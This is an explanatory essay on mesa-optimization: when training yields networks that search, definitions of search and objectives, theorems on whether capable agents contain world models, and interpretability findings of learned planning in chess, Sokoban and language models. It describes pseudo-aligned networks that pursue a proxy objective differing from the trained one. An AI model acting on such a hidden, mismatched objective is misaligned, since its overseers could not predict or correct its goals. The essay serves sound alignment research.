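If training produces a network that searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The base objective is the standard used to evaluate networks during training, and the mesa-objective is the standard the network uses to evaluate its own options. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training found that led to good results.

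Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches for routes to something red would earn full reward there. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, it might plan excellent routes to the red objects instead. The researchers call such a network pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem is their name for the task of closing the gap between the network's objective and the one it was trained on. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a second agent hidden inside it.

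### Why training might favour search

Their main argument is that search copes better with variety. Good performance requires a certain amount of selection, which they measure in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Training can do the selecting by tuning a network's habits, or the network can do some of it while running, by choosing among actions. Suppose training supplies P bits and the environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of selection for itself uses up f(x) of training's bits, and training has to spread the rest over all N versions. The total for each version is

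(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, and building a network that can do 10 bits of its own searching uses 500 of them. With 10 versions, a network that relies on habits gets 100 bits per version, and the searching network gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 versions, the network that relies on habits gets only 10 bits per version, and the searching network gets 5 + 10 = 15. The two get the same number of bits at 50 versions.

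The model favours search partly because it assumes that every maze needs a completely different policy, so a habit learned in one never helps in another. But following walls works in many mazes. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and note that N is vague because we can divide an environment into versions at several levels of detail.

They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. Storing a route through 100,000 junctions with two exits each would take 100,000 bits, while a program that can find a route through any maze might need only a few thousand. A training algorithm that strongly favoured simple solutions could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained the network on a single maze. Search might also arise from the need to predict people. People often optimize, so a network that can reason about them may be able to reuse the same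 mechanism for its own choices.

Wentworth developed the argument from compactness in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, is easier if you first find a route to Sacramento, a smaller problem of the same kind. A network that stores one search routine and applies it to each part of a problem needs less space than one with a separate routine for each part. The shared routine has to accept different targets, so Wentworth expects learned search to be easy to retarget.

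In the comments, Ivan Vendrov denied that training favours short descriptions and said that common training methods favour small parameter values, which is a different kind of simplicity. Vendrov argued that if training did favour compactness, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance drops dramatically after it shrinks by about half. Lucius Bushnaq replied that being able to remove half the parameters shows a lot of redundancy, and that there may be more in combinations of parameters, which deleting individual parameters can't remove. Bushnaq's reply weakens Vendrov's evidence, but it doesn't establish that training favours search over a large collection of habits.

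### What works against it

Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, can be done perfectly with a few rules, so training on them need not produce a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything. Building a search procedure into the system by hand, as programmers do for Go, might also leave less search for the network to learn.

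Search takes time to run, so a training process that penalizes slow networks will tend to produce networks that rely on rules of thumb learned in training instead. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a search algorithm only if the partly built versions already perform better than what came before. A routine that proposes plans may be useless until the network also has one that evaluates them.

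*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, describes two more obstacles to search in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a transformer can take in sequence before it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The layers also don't share parameters, so if a search had to evaluate positions at ten different depths in the network, the network would have to learn the evaluation procedure ten times. This makes search a less compact solution, which weakens the case for expecting it.

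### Five borderline cases

Suppose someone runs a chess engine on a million positions and stores its moves in a table. A program that looks up moves in the table will play exactly like the engine in those positions, but it considers no options and has no objective, so it isn't an optimizer. The engine did all the searching beforehand. The table has no move for any other position, while the engine can search for one.

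A table for the whole of chess would need more than 10^40 entries, so a realistic imitation of the engine would have to find patterns and do some calculation. Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that methods lie on a continuum from brute-force search, through methods such as binary search, to calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Methods like binary search use a problem's structure but still step through possibilities. Demski sees no need to set a cutoff anywhere on the continuum.

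A network that scores every legal chess move and plays the highest-scoring one seems to meet the definition more easily. But an image classifier also picks the highest-scoring label, and Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count classifiers as optimizers. If taking the maximum of a list were enough, nearly every network that makes a choice would qualify.

The meaning of the scores may also matter. If they estimate how likely a human expert is to play each move, the network has no objective of winning. If they estimate the chance of winning, the network ranks moves by something like an objective, but its standard for judging them may be inseparable from its knowledge of chess. Hubinger and colleagues evidently require more than choosing the highest-scoring move at the end, because they thought a network of this kind would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess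 well. AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a podcast interview, discusses networks that play well while choosing each move in a single pass. Only experiments on their internals can show whether they look ahead.

A solver that computes the answer directly has the opposite problem, because it finds the best option without considering any others. Suppose we want the line through the origin that fits some points with the smallest total squared error. The best slope is

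Σxy / Σx²

For the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), this gives 8/5, or 1.6. The program returns the best of infinitely many slopes without evaluating any of them. It also doesn't calculate squared errors, which appear only in the mathematician's derivation of the formula.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that achieves it. Oliver Sourbut objected that this seems to include solving least-squares problems by inverting a matrix, a more general version of the formula above. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for the steps around the calculation, such as thinking of the method and judging whether it will work. Wentworth's definition also specifies only inputs and outputs. It applies to a component inside the system, but it otherwise resembles the behavioural definitions that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to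 avoid.

A person who compares three flats and takes the one with the best combination of rent and commute is searching. If there were 2,000 flats on the market, narrowing them to three took about 9.4 bits of selection, and choosing among the three took only 1.6. *Searching for Search* recommends asking where the bits come from, and here most come from whatever produced the shortlist, which may have been a search or just a habit of looking in one neighbourhood. The person might also be unable to say how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth, so it's unclear how explicitly they represent their objective.

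Hubinger and colleagues use people as their main example of a mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people pursue other goals, and some choose not to have children. Barnett thinks people clearly don't meet the definition, since most of the optimization we do is implicit. That seems too strong if a system only has to search some of the time, but the definition doesn't specify how much of a system's behaviour must come from search.

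The last case is a language model that plans a journey in writing. It drafts three itineraries, rejects one because the connection is too tight, and recommends the cheaper of the other two. If the system includes the text, anyone can read the options and the stated criteria, and the limit on the number of steps no longer applies because the model can keep writing. There may be no search if the system is only the network producing one token. A comment under *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) points out that search is easier to identify when software around a model carries it out, but that the power of this search is hard to judge without understanding the model's internals. The written criteria may also differ from what led the model to reject an itinerary.

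If programmers wrote the loop that prompts the model for plans and compares them, the model didn't learn the search. If the model learned to draft and reject plans during training, the model and its text together look much more like a mesa-optimizer.

### Selection and control

Demski responded to the search definition in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that it covers only one kind of optimization. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each, and eventually outputs one of them. Trying a bad option only wastes time. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course as it flies, and each adjustment affects which paths it can still take.

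The distinction between selection and control affects how we measure optimization. A selection process comes with its own set of options and its own objective, so we can compare its choice with a random one. A controller such as a missile takes only one path, so choosing a baseline for it is much harder.

Demski's examples of controllers include thermostats, plants and missiles. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably steers by a formula, without comparing alternatives. If so, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back moves in the real game, but it contains a selection process because it can examine and discard any number of possible moves before playing one. We can judge it as a selector by how well it picks moves according to its own model of the game, and as a controller by whether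 it wins.

Some problems have features of both selection and control. A gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds can return to any machine, as in selection, but every pull costs money, so Demski counts this as control. An efficient search algorithm also has to decide which option to examine next. Each examination takes time, so that decision is a control problem. Demski ended up unsure whether selection and control are kinds of system or ways of analysing one.

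In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, while a mesa-controller is any trained model that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. The planner that counts keys is both, and the reflex agent is only a mesa-controller. Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" includes every highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding totally myopic models, such as one that answers each question without steering anything beyond that answer, but didn't have a precise definition of myopia.

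Demski also considered a criterion that requires an objective but not search. A model would qualify if it represented its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combined the two to decide what to do. A program that receives a function and uses calculus to find the function's lowest point would arguably qualify, although it doesn't try different options. This criterion may be better than search for someone who wants to read a network's goal.

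### Searching with a map

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) makes a different distinction, between searching the territory directly and searching a map of it. Suppose you have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. You could use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight and with the best rock so far, keeping the better one. Or you could first weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and make the comparisons there. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first works on the rocks themselves and the second on a map of them.

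The spreadsheet takes more work to prepare and can contain errors, but you can also use it to answer other questions, such as which rocks together weigh 10 kilograms. Wentworth suggests that search in a map seems more powerful because you can build the map before you know the task and then use it for many tasks. A commenter added that you still have to guess what to record, since a list of weights won't help you find the most beautiful rock.

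Wentworth ends the essay by asking how to recognize a map inside a physical system, or a search running on it. A researcher inspecting a network faces the same question.

### Attempts at a definition for neural networks

*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), a project that trained small transformers to find the shortest paths through mazes, describes search as a process that might explore several sequences of actions in parallel and evaluate which best achieves a goal. Researchers could look for this process inside a network, but search needn't work this way.

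*Searching for Search* points out that people rarely list complete solutions and score them. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, which greatly reduces the number of arrangements they have to consider, though this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A player may also look for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them. If a network did this, its search would run over threats instead of moves, and a researcher looking for a list of candidate moves would wrongly conclude that it wasn't searching.

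*Searching for Searching for Search* tries to cover every variety of search. It lists ten steps a search might include, such as generating, eliminating and comparing options, and splitting or merging groups of them. It then defines search as a process that starts with sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between) and repeatedly turns them into new sets until it settles on one action. The essay calls this definition useless because it is too broad to show what to look for in a network, but a narrower one risks missing whatever form of search the network uses.

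The essay proposes looking for single steps instead, such as evaluating options. "Evaluating" has a narrower meaning than "search", and a researcher who finds a component that evaluates options can try to trace where the options come from and where the scores go. But a network could evaluate options without using one consistent standard, and many of the algorithms covered by the broad definition don't suggest any overall goal.

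### An objective that someone could read

If a network applies one standard to its options, an evaluator could identify that standard before the network's surroundings change. In the mazes with red doors, an evaluator who found the part of the network that scores routes, and saw that it responded to colour and not to shape, could predict the failure without building a maze with a blue door.

*Searching for Search* gives a reason to think that the target might be separate from the rest of the search process. A general-purpose search routine has to accept many different targets, so the target should be an input to the routine and not built into it. If so, an evaluator might be able to read the target and also replace it. But the same routine would also handle subproblems, so an evaluator who looked at the wrong moment might mistake a subgoal, such as getting to the airport, for the purpose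 of the whole trip.

*An observation about Hubinger et al's framework* argues that mesa-objectives and base objectives apply to different kinds of thing, so there is no general way to say whether they agree. For example, training might score a whole network by how many chests it opens across thousands of mazes, while the planner inside the network scores a single route by the number of keys along it. To compare the two, an evaluator would have to work out which routes a key-counting planner would take and how many chests it would open on the way, and the answer would depend on the mazes.

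## Whether reliable success requires an internal model or search

Behaviour alone never entails search, because a lookup table can exactly reproduce any behaviour over a finite time with finitely many possible observations. The table has a row for every possible sequence of observations, and each row gives the next action, so choosing an action involves no search. The chess table that plays like an engine is one example, and it rules out the simplest version of the claim that reliable success requires a certain internal structure. If success did require that structure, an evaluator could infer search from behaviour, and the two kinds of definition would pick out the same systems.

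If each observation is binary, such as whether there is a wall ahead, each additional observation doubles the number of rows such a table needs. Covering every sequence of ten observations takes 2^10 = 1,024 rows. Thirty observations take about a billion rows, and 100 take more than 10^30.

A system with less memory than that has to treat some histories alike. With 20 bits of memory, for example, it has about a million possible states, but there are about two million sequences of 21 binary observations. Some of those sequences must leave it in the same state, and it can't respond differently to them afterward. To succeed, it must treat histories alike only when they call for the same actions. The memory limit rules out the table but not the reflexes. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, gives the example of mazes without loops, where a system can always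 reach the end by keeping to the left-hand wall, with hardly any memory and no search.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest attempt to prove that success requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They consider a regulator that responds to the state of some system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Their theorem is that in the simplest optimal regulator, the response r is a function of the system's state s:

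r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call any regulator of this kind a model of the system.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses a thermostat as its standard example. Suppose the weather is cold or mild equally often, and the room reaches 20°C if the heating is high in cold weather and low in mild weather. If the thermostat always responds this way, the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If it sets the heating low on a tenth of cold days, the room is at 15°C on 5% of all days, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. Setting the heating high on those days moves that 5% to the more common outcome, 20°C, and brings the entropy back to zero.

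The proof generalizes this step. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, we could lower the entropy by shifting probability to whichever outcome was already more common. So an optimal regulator's responses to a given state all lead to the same outcome. It may still choose among them at random, but the choice doesn't affect the outcome, and the simplest regulator always gives the same response.

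In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objected that this isn't what people normally mean by a model. A regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output would count. So would a valve rusted shut, which keeps the flow at zero whatever the pressure, because a constant output is still a function of the system's state. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) makes the same objection to this theorem and to a related principle from control theory. Wentworth also pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it doesn't need to infer anything.

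### What a regulator has to remember

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. He first gave the regulator data about the state instead of the state itself, and had it maximize expected utility. If two sets of data justify the same beliefs about the state, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Its response therefore depends only on the beliefs the data justify. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it worked out those beliefs, and a lookup table could behave the same way.

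The second step was to give the regulator information before it learns its goal. Imagine a courier who hears in the morning how likely a bridge is to be closed, learns the destination in the afternoon, and then chooses between the bridge and a detour. If there is only one possible destination, and the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of closure exceeds 30%, the courier needs to remember only whether it does, which takes a single bit. If there are many possible destinations, each with its own threshold, the courier has to remember the chance itself.

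Wentworth's general condition is that whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs, the best choice differs in at least one situation that might come up later. An optimal regulator's memory must then distinguish between the two sets. If the regulator also stores as little information as possible, its memory won't distinguish between data that justify the same beliefs. Its memory then corresponds exactly to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that the data support.

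Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, this conclusion is about the inside of the system. Its weak point is the requirement of minimal storage. A courier with a notebook could copy out the whole report and perform just as well, and a trained network may also have more storage than it needs. Even a minimal memory can hold the posterior in any code, so an evaluator might not recognize it.

### Adapting to a changed environment

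*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions when its environment changes. It describes the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a graph of which variables directly influence which, together with the probabilities involved. The agent makes one decision, and we know its utility function. The paper assumes that the decision can't affect the parts of the environment that matter to utility, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. The changes are a wide range of interventions, which set a variable or transform its value, and random mixtures of these interventions.

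The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella and can't see the sky. Carrying it reduces utility by 1, and getting wet reduces it by 4. We want to find p, the chance of rain under a cloudy sky. We tell the agent that somebody will make the sky cloudy with probability q and will otherwise prevent rain. The chance of rain is then qp, so the umbrella is worth carrying if 4qp > 1. If an optimal agent starts carrying it when q passes 1/2, p must be 1/2.

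Interventions also separate causes from correlations. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely, so an agent that knows someone has done this should ignore the reading. An agent that had learned only that low readings accompany rain would still take an umbrella.

Richens and Everitt proved that the optimal policies for all these interventions determine the causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered probabilities are off by an amount roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies.

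These assumptions exclude an agent in a maze, whose moves change what happens next. They also require the agent to know which intervention has taken place. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed the first restriction in 2025 by extending the result to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. Yamin and colleagues removed the second. Suppose every good route in two kinds of maze passes through a junction that looks the same in both, but the chest is to the left in one kind and to the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the junction with different memories in each kind.

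But a single bit meaning "turn left" would be enough for that, and it isn't a model of a maze. To recover the environment's dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the memory also holds enough information to predict each action's value for a further set of goals that test the results of single steps.

An agent that satisfies Richens and Everitt's conditions doesn't misgeneralize, because it scores well on the stated utility function after every shift they consider. An agent that hoards keys fails the conditions if utility is measured by the number of open chests. It might satisfy a version of them if utility is measured by the number of keys it has, and it would then need an accurate causal model of whatever affects its supply of keys.

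### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

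|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose the agent can attempt a jump that works 70% of the time. We ask it to make ten attempts and to aim for either at most r successes or more than r, a choice it must commit to with its first action. When r is 6, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%, so an optimal agent chooses "more". When r is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it chooses "at most". Someone who knows nothing else about the jump can work out from this switch that it succeeds between about 64% and 74% of the time, and more attempts would narrow that range.

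Even if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101, we can infer the jump's probability from its policy to within about 0.09. But we can't infer transition probabilities from an agent's skill at goals that concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

The paper also reports tests of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

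### How much competence is realistic

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming the same level of skill at every goal. An agent that shops online may predict exactly what happens when it submits an order but predict poorly what happens on pages it never needs. They prove that for any suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state, and any fixed failure rate below 100%, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the policy fails more often than that. This makes the 2025 theorem hard to apply to a real agent, since nobody can check every goal. It doesn't refute the theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof uses only a small family of goals.

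Their alternative certifies one transition at a time. In the jumping example, the agent would choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For an agent that makes no mistakes, this gives an error of at most 1/(2(n + 1)), where n is the number of attempts, or about 0.045 for ten attempts. However, the certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, because it checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. An evaluator can therefore use it to check what an agent knows about transitions whose probabilities the evaluator already knows, but not to learn unknown probabilities.

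In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tests, each of which amounts to a bet between two alternatives. If one side has a 75% chance of winning and the agent's success rate is 10% below the best possible, it chooses the wrong side 15% of the time. If the odds are 51 to 49, it can choose the wrong side every time and its success rate will be only 4% below the best possible. So good performance requires an agent to make a distinction only if failing to make it would noticeably lower the agent's success rate on the tests.

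This fits the key mazes well. An agent can succeed where keys are scarce without representing that spare keys are useless, which it would need to know when keys become common. Nayebi also extends the argument to agents that can't see the whole state. Such an agent's memory must distinguish histories that predict clearly different results, again only for the results that the tests cover.

### A model, an objective or a search

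All these theorems reach some conclusion about a model, though Conant and Ashby's is only that responses depend on the state. None shows that a system contains an objective, because they all start from one. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function. In the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, the agent receives its goal as an input, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two key collectors, which receive no such input. It is a closer fit for language models that follow instructions.

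Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the environment, while Richens and colleagues infer the model from the policy and the goal. An evaluator who knows only the policy therefore has difficulty inferring either one. For example, an agent that walks past a chest may not want what is inside, or it may believe that the chest is empty.

The theorems don't establish search either. Richens and colleagues' theorems start from a policy, so their conclusions hold for every system with that policy. You could recover the same transition probabilities from a table of the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Wentworth, Nayebi, and Yamin and colleagues do draw conclusions about memory, but not about how the system uses its memory to choose an action.

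A real system probably couldn't store such a table, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. A practical agent would then have to compute its choices as it went along, but this needn't involve search. In the jumping example, an agent could store the number 0.7, multiply it by the number of attempts, and choose "more than r" whenever r is below the result. It would have an explicit model of the jump and would handle any number of attempts without trying out any plans.

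Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, using an optimal policy that picks one of the two alternatives with its first action and then moves at random. Random movement works because there is no deadline, so the agent will eventually make all the required attempts. The only reasoning the policy needs is the arithmetic behind the first choice. A time limit might change this, and Cifuentes suggests that the theorem could then fail.

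The result also depends on goals referring to the real state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

### The agent structure problem

No one has yet proved that reliable success requires an internal model or search, a result that would link the two kinds of definition. Wentworth set out the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), and Altair and six colleagues later tried to make it precise. They ask when robustly steering the world towards some outcome implies that a system has three parts. These are a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select among those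 results. A theorem of this kind would establish that the system has a model, an objective and something close to search.

Altair proposes running every policy in a class in every environment in a class, and discarding the policies that perform badly. The environments have to be varied, or a wall-following policy might survive. To remove lookup tables, Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. A shorter policy that behaves like a table must use some regularity in the table's rows, and the hope is that this regularity is agent structure. The limit has to be high enough to allow a real agent. Adding environments for which a table has no rows can also remove it.

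The theorem Altair hopes for would have roughly this form:

degree of agent structure ≥ f(description length, running time, shortfall from ideal performance)

Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate how agent-like it must be inside. Ideally, this value, f, would approach its maximum as the running time grew and the shortfall in performance vanished. Altair doesn't yet call the claim a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure or settled which environments to include. The claim could also be false, because there may be a family of policies that perform perfectly in the long run and have no agent structure. Altair would find a proof that it is false just as exciting.

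A proof would let an evaluator infer from sustained success that a system represents some objective, but not that it represents the intended one. Altair notes that a policy can score well on one utility function while trying to increase a sufficiently similar one. For example, an agent that seeks keys can score well on a different objective in mazes where keys are scarce.

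## What has been found inside trained networks

The theorems don't settle whether any trained network searches, so researchers have had to examine the networks' internals. To show that a network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, they would need to find options inside it, an objective that scores them, and a choice that depends on the scores. Most experiments have found only some of these.

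### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as where a chess piece will land two moves later. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. The probe might have computed part of the answer itself, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

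An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many steps ahead, but the task needs no planning.

Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. They can set some activations to zero (ablation), add a chosen pattern to them (steering), or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching). To use patching on a chess network, for example, they could run it on two positions that differ by one pawn, then copy the activations for a single square from the second run into the first. If the network's top-ranked move changes, the activations for that square affected the ranking.

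### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes them easier to interpret.

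To find positions that are hard to solve at a glance, the researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should matter before the knight has moved.

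The researchers altered each position slightly, in ways that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing square of the player's first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

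A probe could also predict that future landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. One component often carries information from the future landing square to the immediate one. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that this is only part of search, since they followed a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that Leela looks ahead up to seven moves and found some evidence that it considers alternative lines, though both varied a lot with the position. An objective for comparing those lines has still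 not been found.

Leela has an output that estimates the chance of winning, but it would be a mistake to take this as its objective, because Leela sometimes plays a move that this output rates below the right one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They found thousands of puzzles where a middle layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. In 97% of these, Leela's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

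Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The network represented the right continuation, and this representation still affected the output, though somewhat less than in the puzzles Leela solved. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the late layers tended to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. An evaluator who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong moves.

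### Plans for pushing boxes

Some of the best evidence of learned planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks run several rounds of computation before each move, and they learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe received the activations for only one square and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve the level itself. The predicted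 directions nevertheless formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed course after reaching an obstacle.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

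The plans also improved when the agent had more time. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of a level, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the ability to benefit from extra time appeared along with the internal plans. But the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came mainly from observing how they changed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how a similar network makes those changes. It stores information in 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels, where a high value on a square means, for example, that a box there will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels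 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right. The network marks possible first moves next to the box and possible last moves next to the target. Its weights then extend both routes square by square. If a route runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing it. If both routes remain open, their values at the box suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

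Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Of these examples, it most closely matches the full search definition, because it has several candidate routes, values that rise and fall with how promising each route is, and a mechanism for choosing between them. Its objective is the least clear part. The pull towards targets comes from weights that respond to target squares, so an evaluator would have to infer the goal from what those weights do.

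The values in the path channels also don't reflect a route's length, even though training penalized the agent 0.1 points for every step. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. In ordinary levels, an evaluator who only watched the agent play and concluded that it preferred short routes would predict its behavior better than one who read only the values and concluded that it had no preference about length.

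Understanding the mechanism let the researchers extend the agent's abilities. It had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, where routes are fairly short. By multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, they got it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line of a couplet, rather than looking for one when it reaches the end. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. Unlike individual neurons, these features often correspond to recognizable concepts.

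In one test, the first line of a poem ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

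The model therefore had two options and worked backwards from the one it chose. The experiment doesn't show why the model chose "rabbit", so we can't tell whether it scored the two words against an objective. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the features they used missed some plans.

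Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a particular word or concept causes the model both to produce it later and to write text that leads up to it. They tested the Qwen-3 family of open models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Continuing with "an" requires predicting "accountant". Of the five sizes whose features they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an", and boosting the corresponding features in two smaller models made them better at it.

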